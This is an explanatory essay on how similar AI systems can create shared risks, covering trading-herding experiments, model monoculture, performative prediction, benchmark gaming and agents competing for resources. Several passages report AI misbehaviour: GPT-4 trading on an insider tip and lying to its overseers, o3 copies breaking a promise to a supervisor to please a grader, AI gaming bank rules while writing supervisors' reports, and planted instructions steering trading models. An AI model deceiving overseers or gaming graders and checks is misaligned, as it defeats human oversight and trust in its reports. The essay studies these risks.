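In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd when they trade. They repeated an experiment from Cipriani and Guarino (2009), replacing its 32 finance professionals with language models. The participants trade an asset that starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing.

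In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In another, the dealer who sets the price doubts that the earlier traders knew anything. The price then adjusts too slowly, and a trader can sometimes profit by copying what most earlier traders did.

Hansen and Lee used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results.

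| | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, price fully adjusts | 61% | 46% |
| Followed their own signal, price adjusts slowly | 97% | 51% |
| Cascades, price fully adjusts | 9% | 19% |
| Cascades, price adjusts slowly | 0% | 12% |

In a cascade, a trader makes the same trade regardless of their private signal. The professionals' figure is around 20% in the 2025 paper, but the table uses the more detailed results in Hansen and Lee's June 2026 slides. When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd.

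Individual models varied widely around these averages. When the price fully adjusted, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, below the professionals' rate. In most of their other decisions, these two followed one of the two possible signals and did not trade on the other.

The models also avoided herding partly by mistake. In one case, after four purchases and one sale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 30 based on a bad signal and chose to sell at a price of 62. It had ignored the earlier trades. With those included, the asset's expected value was 83, so the model should have bought. Hansen and Lee then prompted the models to make the most profitable decisions and gave them guidance on how to do it. In the version with the slow price, cascades rose from 0% to 59% of decisions, and the average expected payoff rose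 from 3.8 to about 15. A trading firm would have good reason to prompt its models the same way, so the low rate of herding may not last in commercial use.

The 2026 slides still use the same four models, which are now several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Two recent papers are less reassuring, though neither repeats the experiment. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language models trading in a simulated market show the same behavioral patterns as human investors. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) finds this vulnerability in groups where each model's decision becomes an input for the others.

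Hansen and Lee expressly leave aside Danielsson's argument about monoculture, and even a perfect replication would not refute it. In their slides, they suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make reactions to news more varied. That follows only if the private information varies, as it does in the experiment, where each trader's signal is drawn separately. The economist Haoyang Liu, discussing the paper at a Dallas Fed conference, pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public. If many systems read the same filings and news, each could rely on its own analysis, ignore what the others do, and still sell at the same moment as they do.

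### Similar models and similar trades

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of similarity directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models from four companies the same 64 market scenarios. They then removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more similar in their remaining behavior. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

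The similarity limits how much diversification can achieve. If the remaining behavior has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average across N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would remove only about half of that variance.

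This supports Danielsson's suspicion that switching to other developers' models would not help much. It also suggests that counting vendors is a poor way to measure monoculture. But the evidence is limited, since the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.

Similar behavior among AI investors can make prices more or less accurate. In simulated markets with one type of language model and some random traders, prices tracked the true value better as the models' share grew. Prices became less accurate as that share grew when every model received commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In that case, pricing errors in markets with only language models were five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures how readily they follow planted instructions.

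*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) comes closest to comparing markets where traders share a model with markets where they use different ones. Li and Bandyopadhyay simulated markets of 15 traders using small open-weight models. After an announcement that a company would issue new shares, markets made up only of Mistral traders always bought and those made up only of Qwen traders always sold. In markets that mixed Mistral, Qwen and Llama, all the orders went the same way in only 4 of 30 cases. Sharing a model therefore produced one-sided trading, but the direction depended on the model. Prices could barely move in these markets, so the experiment doesn't show whether one-sided orders would have set off further selling.

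Mixing models didn't guarantee a mix of orders, because the models differed in when they traded. In a separate test with news of layoffs, adding explanatory text raised Mistral's share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, though Mistral ran only a third of the traders.

### Evidence from real markets

The available market data is evidence against the idea that using AI automatically makes funds trade alike. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of AI-driven hedge funds, against 0.124 for other funds using the same type of strategy. These averages are weaker evidence about crises, because Danielsson expects AI systems to move together most in extreme conditions, and an average can hide that. AI-driven funds were only 2.7% of the sample in 2023, and the comparison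 doesn't identify which of them shared a model.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) appears to find the opposite, a 58% increase in the similarity of AI-adopting institutions' portfolios, but those portfolios are synthetic, generated to match the statistical properties of real filings. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, whose work is summarized in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), found that trading volume drops markedly during ChatGPT outages. This is better evidence that many investors rely on the same tool, but it doesn't show that the tool leads them to buy or sell the same things.

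No published study appears to have used market data to test whether firms using the same model trade more alike than firms using different ones. Researchers would first need to know which firms use which models. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposed registry could supply that information, and Anand and colleagues also want regulators to collect data on the types of AI investors use and how developers train them.

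## When many AI systems optimize against the same metric

The rules for individual banks set out how regulators measure their capital, borrowing and cash. Danielsson calls these rules an unusually good target for AI because they are public and change slowly. An AI system told to maximize profit within the rules could find ways to borrow that don't count as borrowing. It could also find a portfolio that passes a stress test (a simulated crisis) but is just as risky as before. Danielsson calls this "adversarial compliance" because the most damaging gaming is legal. Supervisors would struggle to spot it because the same AI may write the reports they read.

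Danielsson expects these hidden risks to be correlated, because firms use similar AI, and to surface together under stress. The risks could be correlated even if firms used different AI. Suppose the rules treat two bonds as equally safe, although one is riskier and pays more interest. Any bank that wants the most income for its capital will buy the riskier bond, whichever AI it uses. Human bankers did something similar before 2008, when, according to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), banks held on to slices of subprime mortgage securities whose risks they modeled poorly. AI would probably find such gaps between measured and actual risk sooner.

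The rulebook here leads the banks into the same position but doesn't itself create the feedback. The feedback starts when the bond's price falls, the banks' capital shrinks and they all have to sell, as in the ten-bank example.

### Why fixed rules invite gaming

The argument draws partly on Goodhart's law, an idea from the 1970s, which originally held that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. For example, a bank's measured risk may track its real risk well until regulators limit measured risk, which gives the bank a reason to lower the measurement without lowering the real risk.

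The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that people act partly in response to policy, so a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under the next. Economists once found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, workers and firms changed how they set wages and prices, and inflation rose without a lasting fall in unemployment. Similarly, data on how banks behaved under old rules is a poor guide to what their AI will do under new ones.

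AI also makes control a two-stage problem, because the supervisor has to control the firm and the firm has to control its AI. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 traded on an illegal stock tip and lied about it to its overseers, although they had told it that insider trading was unacceptable. Danielsson argues that fines and prison don't restrain AI the way they restrain bankers, and concludes that "we don't know how to incentivise AI". That goes a little far, since developers shape AI behavior with rewards during training, although choosing what to reward is the hard part.

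### What the idea needs outside finance

Outside finance, a shared metric can create endogenous risk only if many systems adjust to it and their adjustments change the metric or the conditions other systems face. If the adjustments also push other systems further in the same direction, the feedback amplifies shocks. Otherwise, it may dampen them.

Goodhart's law requires only one optimizer and a flawed rule. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the rest of its fleet mobile. Danielsson and Uthemann report that the organizers changed the rules after each of its three wins and eventually told its creator to stay away, but there was no population of systems reacting to one another.

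#### Common failure

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can also do harm without a feedback loop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The paper proves that both firms may rationally choose the algorithm but still hire worse people overall than if both had used recruiters. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm to hire relies on the same mistaken judgments as the first, whereas its own recruiter would assess the remaining candidates independently.

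The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0, and ranking errors follow one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's standard models. If each recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm. Their two hires are then worth 2.47 in total on average, compared with 2.48 if the firms use independent recruiters.

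Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people jobless as different algorithms would. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring.

Language models seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the apparent similarity disappears after accounting for some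 questions being harder than others. However, this correction infers difficulty from the models' answers, so it can't distinguish a blind spot that all the models share from a hard question.

For copies of a single model, the effect on group decisions can be large. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents that use the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4. In its experiment, a market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent 70.2%. These are common failures unless one agent's error makes the next more likely or more costly.

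#### Performative prediction

In performative prediction, a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the resulting data, it fits the new model to outcomes that the previous one helped to produce.

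In their simplest example, a coin's bias depends on some feature, and the strength of that dependence is μ + εθ. Here θ is the model's current estimate of the strength, and ε is how much the estimate influences the outcome. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the estimate settles at

θ = μ / (1 − ε).

With μ and ε both at 0.2, it moves from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, in a much wider class of problems, retraining settles if the data is not too sensitive to the model and can fail to settle otherwise.

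A single predictor can create this loop. Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that with several predictors, the outcome can be stable, or chaotic if the predictors update too aggressively. Extending the coin formula shows why the number of predictors matters. If N identical predictors each influence an outcome by ε, and the outcome has no upper limit, each retraining multiplies the previous estimate by Nε instead of ε. The estimates settle only if Nε is below 1, a threshold like the ones for the bridge and the banks.

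Performative prediction is probably the closest existing mathematics to a general theory of endogenous risk, but it measures a model's accuracy rather than the damage the model does. If a lender's high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted, its model is accurate, however much harm results. That accuracy also distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less informative once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns against treating performative prediction as a repackaging of Goodhart's law.

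### Developers and their benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and it became a standard benchmark for new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning it. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about one in six of all 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some solutions had also ended up in models' training data.

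Passing the tests didn't guarantee useful code either. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organization METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written solutions. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests.

There is good evidence that developers adjust to public scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes findings by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and published only the best result. Selecting the best result raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten versions will score about 15 points above their true level on average. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026),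 Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the company had used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results. But reusing a benchmark isn't always so harmful. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found few severe cases of overfitting, in which scores don't carry over to new data.

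Developers' success on a benchmark also changes which benchmark is used. OpenAI recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard to it, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so it may quickly stop being useful too. But replacing a test that is no longer useful corrects the problem rather than amplifying it.

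Rankings could amplify benchmark gaming. If one developer games a benchmark, its rivals drop in rank and have more reason to game it too. Developers face commercial pressure to rank well, since *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a higher rank goes with wider adoption. But it is still conjecture that one developer's gaming leads others to do more of it.

### Models and their graders

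In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. To tell these apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of OpenAI's o3 on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and the other described one that rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

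Copies from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they had learned it rewarded honesty. For copies from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. All the copies came from a single training run without safety training, so these rates are weak evidence about released products. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a model can become more responsive to its grader as training continues. Højmark and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check.

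Graders at different companies may have similar flaws. Kim and colleagues found that when a language model grades others, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks mistakes it shares with them as correct. If several companies used similar models as graders, they could all reward the same mistakes.

A feedback loop would also require the models' answers to change the graders or the data that other models learn from. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark or a frozen grader does not respond when a model gets better at satisfying it. But a developer might, for example, train its next grader on answers that the current one scored highly, and a small bias could then grow with each round, as in the coin example. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, and a developer could interrupt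 the loop by checking its graders against human judgment.

### Agents that share a resource

Competition for a limited resource creates feedback, because each agent's request uses capacity that the others need. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The right choice was to request if total demand stayed within capacity and to hold back if it didn't. The agents saw the demand in recent rounds, so each round's choices could influence later ones.

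If each agent requests at random with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, three agents sharing one unit overload the system in 26% of rounds, and four agents sharing two units overload it in 31%. The language models did much worse, with overload rates of 54% for smaller models and 73% for larger ones, though the two groups also differed in other conditions. Mori and Johnson think agents with similar reasoning drew the same conclusions from the same history and acted together.

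The payoffs may explain part of this. The random rule was designed to protect the system, whereas the agents were instructed to maximize their own payoff. In equilibrium, self-interested players who randomize independently would cause overloads 50% of the time in the first setting and 57% in the second. The smaller models' results are close to these rates, so they could arise without synchronized reasoning.

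*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that mixing models and letting agents learn increases overload when capacity is less than about half the number of agents, and reduces it when capacity is higher. But the result for the "identical" population that did best under scarcity was calculated from coin flips with the right odds, not measured in real language models. Identical agents that learned did worst under scarcity, so variety seems to have helped agents that learn even then.

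Agents can also harm one another by gaining control of a resource. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay for priority. Some repeatedly captured the cheap slots and pushed the others into slower or unaffordable ones. Across the paper's experiments, instructions to behave fairly often failed to prevent such behavior.

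These experiments are the best evidence of endogenous risk outside finance, but a crowded resource differs from a run, in which each departure encourages others. An agent that expects a resource to be crowded has reason to hold back, which should reduce demand in the next round. Mori and Johnson's agents also started each round with full capacity. If failed requests carried over, or if a shortage led agents to hoard, one overload could lead to another, but this has not been tested.

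### The missing price

No published work appears to apply Danielsson and Shin's theory expressly to AI systems outside finance, so for now that extension is an analogy, not an established theory. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) uses research on endogenous risk to study AI agents, but those agents give investment advice. Trivedi and colleagues come close with "endogenous non-stationarity", in which people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to a deployed AI system and so change the environment it faces. But they build on game theory and performative prediction.

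The main reason to doubt the analogy is that most metrics don't work like a market price. When one bank sells a bond, every other holder's capital falls immediately, and a risk limit may force them to sell that day. A higher benchmark score for one AI developer doesn't automatically cost the others money or force them to do anything.

The best reply is that other channels can serve some of the functions of a price. A crowded network slows everyone who uses it, and a metric can affect markets indirectly, as bank rules do. The definition of endogenous risk also doesn't require the reactions to be fast. Trivedi and colleagues observe that AI developers can change their systems within days while institutions may take months, so even a slow feedback loop could move faster than attempts to correct it.

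The reply keeps the concept applicable but removes much of the reason for alarm, because slow feedback loops leave time to intervene. OpenAI, for example, could drop SWE-bench Verified without setting off anything like a fire sale. The analogy is strongest where systems share both a metric and something that transmits losses quickly, such as a market or a network near capacity.

### When variety helps

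Using different models helps much less when the metric is flawed than when the models are, because different models can find the same loophole in the metric. Danielsson and Uthemann advise financial authorities to use different AI from the firms they regulate and to consult several vendors, although the vendors' models may still share mistakes.

Varying the measure is a more direct defense against gaming. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats the datasets in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates, and examines how many datasets a developer would have to train on to come first. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of datasets needed to rig the result, but the exact number can be worked out for any particular benchmark. Extra measures also give developers more feedback to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* explains that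 a leaderboard reveals little about its hidden test if it reports only new records, but that adding rankings reveals more because many more submissions can come first in one of them.

For a shared resource, a little randomness may be enough. Mori and Johnson suggest letting language models do the high-level reasoning and randomizing the final requests. The drawback is that some agents will hold back when they could have been served.

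Variety has drawbacks in hiring and lending too. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when everyone uses one algorithm. They also show that a single system combining many algorithms can do at least as well as those algorithms used separately, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Firms also may not choose variety on their own, even when it would benefit them all, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.
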